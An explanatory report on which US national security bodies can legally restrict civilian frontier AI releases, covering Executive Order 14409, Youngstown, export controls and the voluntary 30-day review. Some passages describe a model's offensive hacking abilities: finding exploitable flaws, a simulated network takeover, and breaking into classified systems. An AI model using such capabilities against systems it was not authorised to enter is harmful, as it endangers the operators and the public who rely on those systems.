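# The US national security agencies and the regulation of civilian AI: their roles, their legal powers and the limits of those powers

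## What lets the US government give orders to a private AI company?

Private companies build the most capable AI models in the United States, and no federal statute requires them to get the government's approval before releasing one. But in 2026 the national security establishment (the defence, intelligence and homeland security bodies, together with the White House staff who coordinate them) became much more involved in those releases. On 2 June President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks developers to give the government up to 30 days of early access to certain models. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export control law to force two models made by Anthropic, a leading developer, off the market. The executive order did not authorise this, so the department needed another source of legal power, and American law has long-standing rules about which sources an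 official may rely on.

### What there is to control

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models of its time. That standard changes quickly. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and within a month OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched its capabilities, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Trump's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), uses the term "frontier models" but does not define it.

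A government could intervene at three stages in the life of such a model: training, internal use and deployment. During training, the developer runs enormous amounts of data through specialised chips. A rule at this stage might cap the computing power or require notice before training starts. During internal use, only the developer's own staff can use the model. Deployment makes it available to users outside the company.

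Anthropic documented how Mythos Preview went through all three. Its *System Card* (2026) reports that early signs during training suggested the model would be unusually capable, and that the company worried it might damage internal systems. For the first time, staff held a 24-hour review before letting colleagues use a new model widely. Internal use began on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. A rule that applied only at deployment would not have covered those six weeks.

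Training produces a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model and try to remove its safeguards. Customers of a company like Anthropic usually have only remote access, which means they use the model over the internet while the weights stay on the provider's servers. Outside organisations got remote access to Mythos Preview either directly from Anthropic or through cloud services such as Amazon Bedrock. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) announced the Bedrock release on the same day.

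An order to withdraw an AI model can work at once if customers use the model remotely, because the provider can switch off access for one customer or for all of them. If the developer has published the model's weights, an order to the developer comes too late to stop its use, because other people already have copies on their own machines.

### Statute, regulation, executive order, request

Federal officials can make demands of a company in several forms, which news reports often confuse. A statute is a law passed by Congress. It can bind any company, within the limits of the Constitution, and can impose penalties. A regulation is a rule that an agency writes under a power granted by statute. It also binds companies, but only within the limits of that statute, and the agency must usually follow set procedures before issuing it.

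An executive order is a written directive from the President, mostly to the President's own subordinates. A House committee wrote in 1957 that such orders "usually affect private individuals only indirectly", a description that the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders* calls widely accepted. An executive order can have the force of law, but only if it rests on either the powers that Article II of the Constitution gives the President or a power that Congress has delegated (Richards, 2021, *Executive Orders*).

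A presidential order that creates a new obligation or penalty needs a basis in the Constitution or a statute. Without one, the President is attempting to legislate, which is a job for Congress (American Constitution Society, 2025). Harry Truman relied on his constitutional position as commander in chief when he desegregated the armed forces in 1948. Donald Trump's April 2020 order to keep meat and poultry plants running through the pandemic applied to private businesses, and cited the Defense Production Act, a statute that lets the President direct certain supplies for national defence.

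Executive orders are also easy to undo, because a new president can rescind them without a vote in Congress. President Biden signed one on AI safety in October 2023, and President Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

A company that declines a government request breaks no law. Executive orders can contain requests, which is part of why the two get confused. Executive Order 14409, for example, lists what officials "shall" do, sometimes within 30 or 60 days, and this includes designing a "voluntary framework" for developers. The Treasury Secretary must follow the order, but companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI can decline to join the framework. They may have their own reasons to join. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) argues that leading firms stand to gain from a scheme they help to design, since it could entrench their position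 against smaller rivals.

### The steel mills

In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court distinguished presidential orders that have legal force from those that only express what the president wants. During the Korean War, the steelworkers' union called a nationwide strike for 9 April 1952. A few hours before it was due to begin, President Truman issued an executive order telling his Secretary of Commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. Sawyer directed the company presidents to stay on as managers for the government. They obeyed under protest and sued him.

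The government's lawyers argued that a President facing a national catastrophe had inherent power to act, as chief executive and as commander in chief. They did not point to a statute. Two existing laws allowed the President to take property under certain conditions, but the government admitted that it had not met those conditions, and it described the procedure in one of the laws as too cumbersome and slow for the crisis. In 1947, Congress had considered letting the government seize plants to settle labour disputes and had voted the idea down.

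Six of the nine justices ruled against Truman. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that the power to issue the order had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and he found it in neither. He rejected the military argument, writing that taking private property to keep production going was "a job for the Nation's lawmakers, not for its military authorities". His reasoning did not depend on whether steel mattered to the war, so Truman could have been right about the danger and still lacked the power to issue the order.

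Judges now rely more on a separate opinion in the same case than on Black's. Justice Robert Jackson, concurring in *Youngstown*, argued that a President's power rises and falls with what Congress has done, and he sorted the possibilities into three groups:

- Congress has authorised the action, expressly or by implication. The President then holds his own powers plus everything Congress can delegate, and a challenger has a steep climb.
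- Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", in which the outcome is likely to depend on events more than on legal theory.
- The President acts against the expressed or implied will of Congress. His power is then at its weakest, and a court can uphold him only by finding that Congress has no say in the matter.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the group where the president's power is weakest. He reasoned that Congress had not left the subject open, because it had passed three procedures for obtaining private plants or their output, and Truman had used none of them. Richards notes that the Court has since treated the groups as points along a spectrum from clear authorisation to clear prohibition.

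If a President ordered a developer not to release a model and cited no statute, government lawyers would try to place the order in the zone of twilight, because Congress has passed no general law on the release of AI models. The developer would answer that Congress has legislated on exports, emergencies and defence production, with conditions attached to each, and that a President who skips those conditions is in the same legal position as Truman when he seized the steel mills. According to Just Security's analysis, courts would quickly stop any permit system that lacked a plausible statutory basis. That is probably right for a standing system covering a whole industry. It is harder to predict how courts would treat a brief halt to one model in an acute crisis, because Jackson gave so much weight to events.

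The statute that the government cites must also authorize the specific order. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down tariffs that Trump had imposed under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law that lets a President restrict certain foreign transactions after declaring an emergency. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026), six justices held that the law's power to "regulate" imports does not include the power to tax them. Three of the six also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it takes a step of extraordinary economic or political significance. The other three thought an ordinary reading of the text was enough.

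That case also shows how long an unlawful order can last. The lower courts had ruled against the tariffs but paused their own rulings during the appeals, so the tariffs stayed in force until the Supreme Court decided, more than a year after Trump had announced the first of them. In the steel case, too, an appeals court suspended the order against Sawyer on the day the trial judge issued it. Importers can hope for a refund, but a developer whose model is at the frontier for only a few months may win its case after the model has lost most of its commercial value.

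### Why the question became urgent in April 2026

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says the company did not put Mythos Preview on general sale because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Over a few weeks, the company said, the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. Anthropic gave access to 11 partner organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 others that maintain important software, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools.

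Most of this was the developer's account of its own product, but a government body also tested the model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking exercises. No model had succeeded at that level before April 2025. The institute also had the model attack a simulated company network. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which the institute estimated would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had done. The network had no one defending it, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute would not say whether it could break into a well-defended system. Despite that limitation, the test supports the core of Anthropic's claim.

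Anthropic held the model back because it judged the model too dangerous for general sale. No statute required this, and neither did the company's own safety policy, according to a footnote in the system card. A different firm with an equally capable model could have judged otherwise. By October 2026 Anthropic was offering a later version, Mythos 5.1, to security professionals who passed its checks.

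The Trump administration had spent its first year withdrawing the government from such decisions. A few weeks after Trump rescinded the Biden order, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future would be won "by building" and not by worrying about safety. Mythos Preview then alarmed both Silicon Valley and Washington, according to NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*. By early May the White House was drafting an order on new models, but officials disagreed about what it should do. Kevin Hassett, the President's chief economic adviser, spoke of releasing models only after they had been proven safe, "just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Government, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). This would be licensing, which makes an activity illegal until the government approves it. Other officials, Axios reported,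 wanted the government to see new models first without being able to block them. The order of 2 June took this second approach. Even so, it was a fundamental shift from the administration's earlier hands-off approach, as Cameron (2026) noted in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*.

### Seeing, advising, refusing to buy, forbidding

Hassett and his colleagues were arguing about two separate powers, and the government has at least four over a frontier model.

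At present, officials need a developer's consent to test a model before its public release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing unit in the Commerce Department, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, which no outside customer would get.

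The power to advise lets officials act on the results by telling a developer about a weakness, pressing for a fix, or suggesting which organisations should get the model first. The developer can release the model without following their advice.

As a customer, the government can refuse to buy from a company. The Pentagon did this in early 2026, when it declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and cut the company off from defence work. Such a refusal can cost a company a lot of money, but the company is still free to sell to everyone else.

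Only the power to forbid a release can keep a model from the public against its developer's will. *Youngstown* matters most here, because an official who forbids a release needs authority from a statute or a clause of the Constitution. The Commerce Department cited export control law when it acted against Anthropic in June. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that Congress may want to consider that action alongside the voluntary framework, including its effect on companies' willingness to cooperate.

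## Which national security bodies deal with frontier AI, and what may each one do?

At least nine federal bodies deal with frontier AI on national security grounds. Of these, only the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security has forced frontier models off the market. The National Security Agency (NSA) leads the review of new models under Executive Order 14409, but it can give binding instructions only about the government's own systems.

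| Body | Task in frontier AI | Main legal source | Whom it can bind | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Decides which models count as "covered"; tests hacking ability; advises developers on security | Executive Orders 12333 and 14409; National Security Directive 42 | Federal bodies that run national security systems | No |
| Department of Defense, also called the Department of War | Buys and uses models; defends military networks | Title 10 of the US Code; procurement law | The armed forces; contractors, through their contracts | No, though it can refuse to buy |
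| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Directs the defence of civilian federal networks; helps design the review of new models | Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 | Federal civilian agencies | No |
| National Cyber Director | Advises the President; coordinates cyber policy | National Defense Authorization Act for 2021 | No company | No |
| National Security Council staff | Coordinate security policy across departments | National Security Act of 1947 | No company | No |
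| Director of National Intelligence | Leads the intelligence agencies; chairs the President's AI task force | Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004 | Intelligence agencies | No |
| Department of Energy | Supplies computing power and nuclear expertise | Atomic Energy Act of 1954 | Its laboratories; anyone who handles restricted nuclear weapons data | Perhaps, if the release would disclose such data |
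| Treasury | Runs a clearinghouse for software flaws; helps design the review of new models | Executive Order 14409; sanctions laws | No one under the order; companies and individuals under sanctions laws | Not under the order |
| Commerce: Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Tests models by agreement | The statute of its parent body, NIST | No one, beyond what a developer agrees to | No |
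| Commerce: Bureau of Industry and Security | Requires licences for exports of controlled technology | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Companies and individuals that export it | In effect yes, as in June 2026 |
| Federal Trade Commission (a civilian regulator, for comparison) | Investigates unfair or deceptive business practices | Federal Trade Commission Act of 1914 | Most companies | Not in advance; it can act against an unlawful practice |

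### The NSA's mandate

The NSA intercepts and decodes foreign communications, and it helps to protect the government's most sensitive computer systems. Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981 and later presidents amended, covers both jobs. It lets the agency collect signals intelligence for foreign intelligence and counterintelligence purposes, and it makes the agency's director the National Manager for National Security Systems. Joshua Rudd, the current director, discussed that role in written answers to the Senate Intelligence Committee before his confirmation (2026). The director also commands US Cyber Command, which conducts the military's cyberspace operations.

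Federal law defines a "national security system" as an information system that an agency, or a contractor acting for one, uses for intelligence, for cryptology related to national security, for commanding troops or as part of a weapon. Systems that hold classified information also count. The NSA's role as National Manager therefore covers a classified Pentagon network that runs a copy of a model, but not the servers from which the developer sells the same model to the public.

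An interagency committee has overseen these systems since 1990, when National Security Directive 42 created it. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) re-established the committee under a chair from the National Security Council staff. Its members represent agencies including the Department of Defense and the Office of Management and Budget.

The NSA works with AI companies through its AI Security Center. It now calls this the Super Intelligence Security Center because the White House told agencies to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official documents, according to GovCIO Media's *White House order creates voluntary AI framework for developers*. The centre promotes secure AI "within U.S. National Security Systems and the Defense Industrial Base" (the companies that supply the military), according to NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center*,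 so its remit does not cover ordinary commercial releases.

Executive Order 14409 made the NSA director responsible for deciding, after consulting other officials, which models count as covered frontier models. That decision places no duty on the developer.

Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026) reports that Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told a conference in August 2026, "We want access to all the models." He said many conversations with frontier developers were under way but did not name the companies or say whether any had handed over an unreleased system. "Access" could mean using a model through the company's own service, running a copy inside a government network, or testing a model for security. A subscription would be enough for the first. Kosiba cited no power to demand access.

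One security body's decision can cut off another's access to an AI model. When the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic in June, parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to the company's Mythos 5 model, which the agency was using to look for weaknesses in government systems. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said Rudd had told him that Mythos broke into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours (Defense One, 2026).

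The NSA may have more influence in practice than its mandate suggests. On 6 December, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them. According to the article, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration then reportedly asked the companies to pause that work, and it was unclear whether all of them did. The article also reported that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models".

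VandeHei did not name the models or his sources, and he cited no legal basis for the rejections. Two days later, the NSA disputed the reports that it had asked for a pause (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). But it did not say whether it had made such a request (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*). A company could have refused such a request, but to block a release by order, officials would have needed a power that the NSA's mandate does not include.

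### CISA's directives

CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security, defends civilian federal networks and advises the operators of critical infrastructure, such as hospitals and power grids. Its strongest legal tool is the Binding Operational Directive, which the Federal Information Security Modernization Act defines as a compulsory direction to an agency to safeguard federal information and systems. AI developers are not agencies, so the directives do not bind them. The directives also do not cover national security systems, and the act gives comparable powers over certain military and intelligence systems to the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence.

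Executive Order 14409 stays within these limits. It required CISA to issue directives and guidance within 30 days to speed up the defence of "civilian Federal Government information systems". For organisations outside the federal government, including rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, the order provides only for CISA to make security tools easier to get. These tools can include covered frontier models where appropriate.

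A directive to agencies can still hurt a company. In 2017 the Department of Homeland Security told civilian agencies to remove software made by Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus firm. Kaspersky lost its federal customers but could keep selling to American households and businesses until 2024, when the Commerce Department banned those sales under a separate power over technology from foreign adversaries. A CISA directive against an AI model would likewise remove it from civilian agencies' computers but leave it on sale everywhere else.

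### The White House staff and the intelligence director

The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, runs an office that Congress created to advise the President on cybersecurity. Executive Order 14409 requires the NSA director to consult him, among other officials, before designating a model. The National Security Council staff, under the national security adviser, coordinate the departments and prepare decisions for the President. These officials can greatly influence which agency acts and when, but they need an agency with a statutory power if they want to compel a company to do something.

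The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA. In October 2026 Trump also made him head of a new "Super Intelligence Force", a task force that coordinates federal AI policy and reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal...* (2026). Its members include Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026).

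The task force's charter, adopted on 15 October, gave it 120 days to settle how the government should handle the technology. Its leaders had already warned AI companies that "delayed notification" of incidents "will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Michael is to build a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards). The task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting. Without a new law or rule, it can enforce its warning about late notification only through powers its members' agencies already have. Ferguson's commission has considerable powers of that kind, while Clayton's office has none over a commercial developer's releases.

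### What NSPM-11 tells the agencies to do

Three days after signing Executive Order 14409, Trump signed a directive on the government's own use of AI. That directive, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), is addressed to 15 officials, including the secretaries of Defense, Energy and the Treasury but not the Secretary of Commerce.

The first part of the memorandum covers the adoption of AI. Agencies must make the most advanced frontier models available to national security staff "without delay" and use several suppliers. Defence and intelligence agencies had 120 days to change their purchasing procedures so they could bring in new models quickly. White House officials had 90 days to draw up a plan for computing resources, including a range for testing AI in national security work.

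The memorandum requires agencies to check that the AI systems they adopt are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards given objectives, and controllability as the ability to monitor and correct the system. The Secretary of Defense, through the NSA director, and the Director of National Intelligence had 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security. The tests are for agencies that buy or use AI. A model that fails them may be unfit for a military network, but its developer can still sell it to the public.

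The security provisions deal with two dangers. The first is that a supplier might switch off or alter a system that soldiers rely on. Agencies must prevent this through contract clauses "or other means", and must end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year. The second danger is theft, including malicious distillation, in which a rival trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The memorandum directs Defense, Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies", so participation is voluntary for the companies. These partnerships may include sharing intelligence about threats, jointly attacking models to find weaknesses, and helping to vet staff.

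President Trump's NSPM-11 replaced President Biden's 2024 memorandum, which made the Commerce institute that later became CAISI the government's main contact for voluntary testing of frontier models. NSPM-11 gives Commerce no such role, and the partnerships it creates belong to the security agencies and the Energy Department.

The memorandum also forbids unlawful surveillance and holds commanders and agency heads responsible for protecting civil liberties. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, dismissed the wording on constitutional rights as "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). Outsiders will find it hard to judge whether that criticism is fair, since the memorandum provides for a classified annex and creates no right enforceable in court. Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded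 hearings on whether the rush to adopt AI would leave Americans exposed, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*.

### Defense, Energy and Treasury

The Department of Defense deals with AI developers mainly as a customer. In May 2026 it announced agreements with eight companies to run their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). The department can use contracts to set conditions that no regulation imposes. It can also exclude a supplier it considers a risk, as it did with Anthropic.

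The Energy Department owns the national laboratories, which have some of the government's largest computers and its nuclear weapons experts. In November 2025 Trump directed it to build a digital platform for the nation's scientific data under the Genesis Mission, the Associated Press (2025) reported. NSPM-11 extends that programme to national security work. The department also administers the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts information about the design of nuclear weapons even when a private person works it out. In 1979 the government used the act to obtain a court order that temporarily stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb. A model that could disclose such information might fall under the same restrictions, but the act would give officials no power over a model whose danger lies in hacking.

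Treasury is a less obvious choice for a prominent role, but Executive Order 14409 makes it one of three departments that design the review of new models, alongside Defense and Homeland Security. The order also puts Treasury in charge of forming a clearinghouse where AI companies and infrastructure operators can coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. Companies take part voluntarily. The Congressional Research Service noted that Treasury did not specifically request money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget. Sanctions law gives the department compulsory powers over foreign transactions, but the order does not rely on them.

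### Commerce's two arms

The Commerce Department contains both the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's most cooperative AI tester, and the office that took Anthropic's models off the market. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a research body that develops measurements and voluntary standards.

Five leading developers had signed testing agreements with CAISI by May 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI signed in August 2024, and CAISI has since renegotiated their agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed on 5 May 2026. Their agreements cover joint research and testing before and after release, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed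 frontier AI national security testing agreements*. Meta had not signed one, and in late June the White House was pressing it to submit its models for voluntary review, Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*.

The Congressional Research Service noted that the original agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not require the government to publish its findings. CAISI published some work anyway, including evaluations that identified security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In June the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House was reining in the unit. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and the President's science adviser about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. His letter (Office of Senator Budd, 2026) praised the NSA's expertise and asked the White House to let CAISI work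 alongside the NSA and publish where possible. If the reports are right, the White House can silence its own testers far more easily than it can stop a developer, because CAISI's staff work for the President.

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Bureau of Industry and Security require a licence for exports of controlled technology, with civil and criminal penalties for violations. The bureau has no general power to approve AI models for sale inside the United States. It was able to force Anthropic to withdraw two models in June because export law covers some dealings with foreigners even inside the country, and companies offer models to users of many nationalities at once.

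### A civilian regulator with subpoenas

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has no special responsibility for national security, but it can compel an AI company to hand over information. In October 2026 the commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The commission reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to the Axios article *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

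A company can challenge an FTC subpoena, but if it refuses to comply, the commission can ask a federal court to enforce the demand, and the court can punish continued refusal as contempt. The NSA has no comparable power to examine a commercial model. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allows the government to compel communications companies to assist with surveillance of foreign targets, and the NSA benefits from that, but the act does not entitle the agency to test a company's product before launch.

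The FTC can also act on what it learns. In 2021 it reached a settlement that made Everalbum, a photo app company, delete facial recognition algorithms built with its users' pictures. To treat a practice as unfair, however, the commission must show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh. A company that describes its model honestly and sells it to careful customers might not be acting unfairly under that test, even if the NSA considered the model a serious danger to military networks.

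## What does the voluntary notice period ask AI developers to do?

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 directs the Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security departments to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. As the order describes it, developers "would be able to" ask whether a new model counts as a covered frontier model, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and help choose the trusted partners who get the model next. The departments finished the framework by their deadline of 1 August 2026, but the White House has refused to publish it, so outsiders have to work mainly from the order itself.

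### The classified benchmark

The first task in the White House text is to "develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process" for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. Officials must also set the level of capability at which a model becomes covered. The definition considers only hacking ability, so a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was poor at breaking into computers would fall outside it. The departments are to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", which gives a company no right to see its own results.

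The Director of the NSA decides which models are covered. The Director must consult the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser and the Director of CISA, along with other Defense Department representatives where appropriate, but does not need their agreement. The order does not require the Director to consult the Commerce Department on this decision, even though the department's testing unit, CAISI, has evaluated unreleased models for years. The department is consulted, through NIST, on the overall design of the framework.

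The order is unclear about what the Director determines. The words "such a determination" follow a clause about setting the threshold, so on a literal reading the Director sets the threshold and the order does not name anyone to apply it to a particular model. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, assumes that the Director also designates individual models. That reading is more sensible, because a threshold has no effect until someone applies it.

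A developer cannot calculate in advance whether its model will cross a classified threshold. The previous federal threshold was public and set at 10²⁶ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) during training, so a company could work out its model's total before spending any money on training. But computing power is a poor measure of danger, as De Mooy acknowledges. A developer can stop training just below the threshold, or make a finished model much more capable with inexpensive further training. She suggests that the government keep its tests secret but publish a simple screening rule so that developers know when to expect a review. Export rules have long worked in a similar way, with published limits on features such as the key length of encryption software.

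Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, had urged the White House in May to select developers for review instead of individual models. It argued that a system's capabilities also depend on its computing power and its scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks. The order still requires testing each model separately. A model could therefore score below the threshold by itself but become much better at hacking once a customer connects it to the right tools, unless the secret benchmark accounts for this.

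### The developer makes the first move

Under section 3(b), a developer can "engage the Federal Government" to find out whether a model under development is covered. The phrase "under development" lets a company ask before it has finished training, when the answer could still affect its plans. The order sets no date for asking and does not provide for reassessing the model if later training makes it more capable. It also has no penalty for a developer that never asks, and section 3(c) disclaims any mandatory licensing.

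If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it. The order does not specify whether the government gets remote access or a copy of the weights. It calls for "appropriate" protection of the developer's secrets, including against dishonest insiders, and for limits on how officials use and disclose what they receive. These safeguards matter most if the government holds the weights, because a thief could then take the whole model.

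The order asks for little beyond access. It does not ask the developer to hand over its own test results, switch off the model's safeguards for the testers or fix the weaknesses they find. The framework may ask for some of these.

### Thirty days before what?

The government can have access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it "to other trusted partners". The word "other" implies that the government is the first trusted partner. The model would therefore go to the government, then to selected organisations such as banks or software companies, and then to the public. The order sets no minimum or maximum time between the partners' access and public release.

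Many news reports misstated when the 30 days fall. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, wrote in *Fortune* that they come before public release. Other accounts, including an alert by the law firm King & Spalding, described the whole scheme as a review before public release, which is true but leaves out the partners. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) reported the timing correctly on the day the order was signed.

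The difference would have mattered for Claude Mythos Preview, the model that prompted the order. Anthropic announced partner access to it on 7 April 2026 and did not put it on general sale. Had the order been in force, the government's 30 days before partner access could have started on 8 March. *Fortune* reported that the period runs before public release. Under that incorrect reading, it would not have started, and officials would have had no early look at the model. Anthropic's staff would already have been using the model for 12 days by 8 March, because the order does not ask for notice before internal use.

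The nonprofit Protect Democracy, which is suing to obtain the framework, reads the order more broadly. Its *Complaint* (2026) describes the 30 days as "exclusive access" before a developer gives the model to "any other entity". The order does not use the word "exclusive", and it mentions only trusted partners. It leaves open whether a developer could, for example, show the model to an independent safety tester during those 30 days.

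De Mooy points out that the order does not say when the 30 days start, on what grounds officials could extend them, or what happens when they run out. Under the order as written, the end date depends on the developer's plans for its partners. She proposes letting the developer release the model once a fixed period ends, unless the government cites a specific legal power to restrict it. The government would give up little if it has such a power, and the developer would know exactly when it could stop waiting.

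### Choosing the trusted partners

The third part of the framework lets a developer "collaborate with the Federal Government to select trusted partners". Under the order, their early access is meant to promote "secure innovation" and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The order does not define a trusted partner, specify how many there should be or establish who decides if the company and the officials disagree.

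Anthropic chose its own partners for Mythos Preview in April. Under the order, officials help choose such partners. Early access is commercially valuable because an organisation that has it can secure its systems and start building products before its competitors. De Mooy wrote in August that roughly 100 organisations had access to restricted models and that the government had published no criteria for choosing them. She worries that small firms, researchers and civil society groups will never have the standing to negotiate access.

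The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* gives the hypothetical example of an administration that, with no public rules to follow, approves the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election but leaves out the Democratic National Committee. The think tank does not allege that anything like this has happened. But because the partner lists are secret, outsiders would struggle to find out if it did.

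### From 90 days to 30

The White House first planned for Trump to sign the order on 21 May. The day before, it invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to an Oval Office ceremony. It called the event off about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying in, according to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026). David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, had phoned the President that morning and, in one official's words, "derailed it". Sacks reportedly passed on an industry fear that voluntary review would become de facto licensing and help China catch up. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to endanger the American lead.

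The draft that Trump declined to sign would have given the government up to 90 days with a model. Some industry officials had pushed for 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR. A long window puts participating developers at a disadvantage because they release their models later than rivals that do not take part. The 90-day window would also have strained the testers. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, noted that developers had recently released six models in three months. If all six had qualified, 90-day reviews would have kept about six models under examination at any time, compared with about two for 30-day reviews.

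Both the May draft and the signed order were voluntary. Frazier and Rozenshtein quote section 3(c) of the leaked draft, which disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", and the signed order repeats that section word for word. The leaked text therefore does not support reports that the draft was mandatory, which would make the signed order a major retreat. Pressure for compulsory testing came from elsewhere, including from Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and more than 60 other figures in Trump's political movement, who wrote to him days before the planned ceremony.

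Work on the text continued after the cancellation. A seven-page draft order dated 24 May is among the records the government is withholding from Protect Democracy. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), the government describes the draft as including a discussion between the National Cyber Director's office and the Office of Legal Counsel (which advises the executive branch on the law) about legal authorities.

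Trump signed the order in private on 2 June. BGR found two notable differences from the May draft: the window had shrunk to 30 days, and the Commerce Secretary had been added to the officials the departments must consult. Sean Cooksey, a BGR managing director and former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the shorter window a minor win for the technology industry but considered the two documents practically the same. He suggested that Sacks had won the battle over the delay but "lost the war". A June analysis in Just Security praised the benchmark as "a sturdy foundation" but argued that the administration had undermined it by not making the review binding.

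### The framework that few people have read

On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The benchmark and the thresholds are classified. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the framework itself was unclassified at that point. An official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

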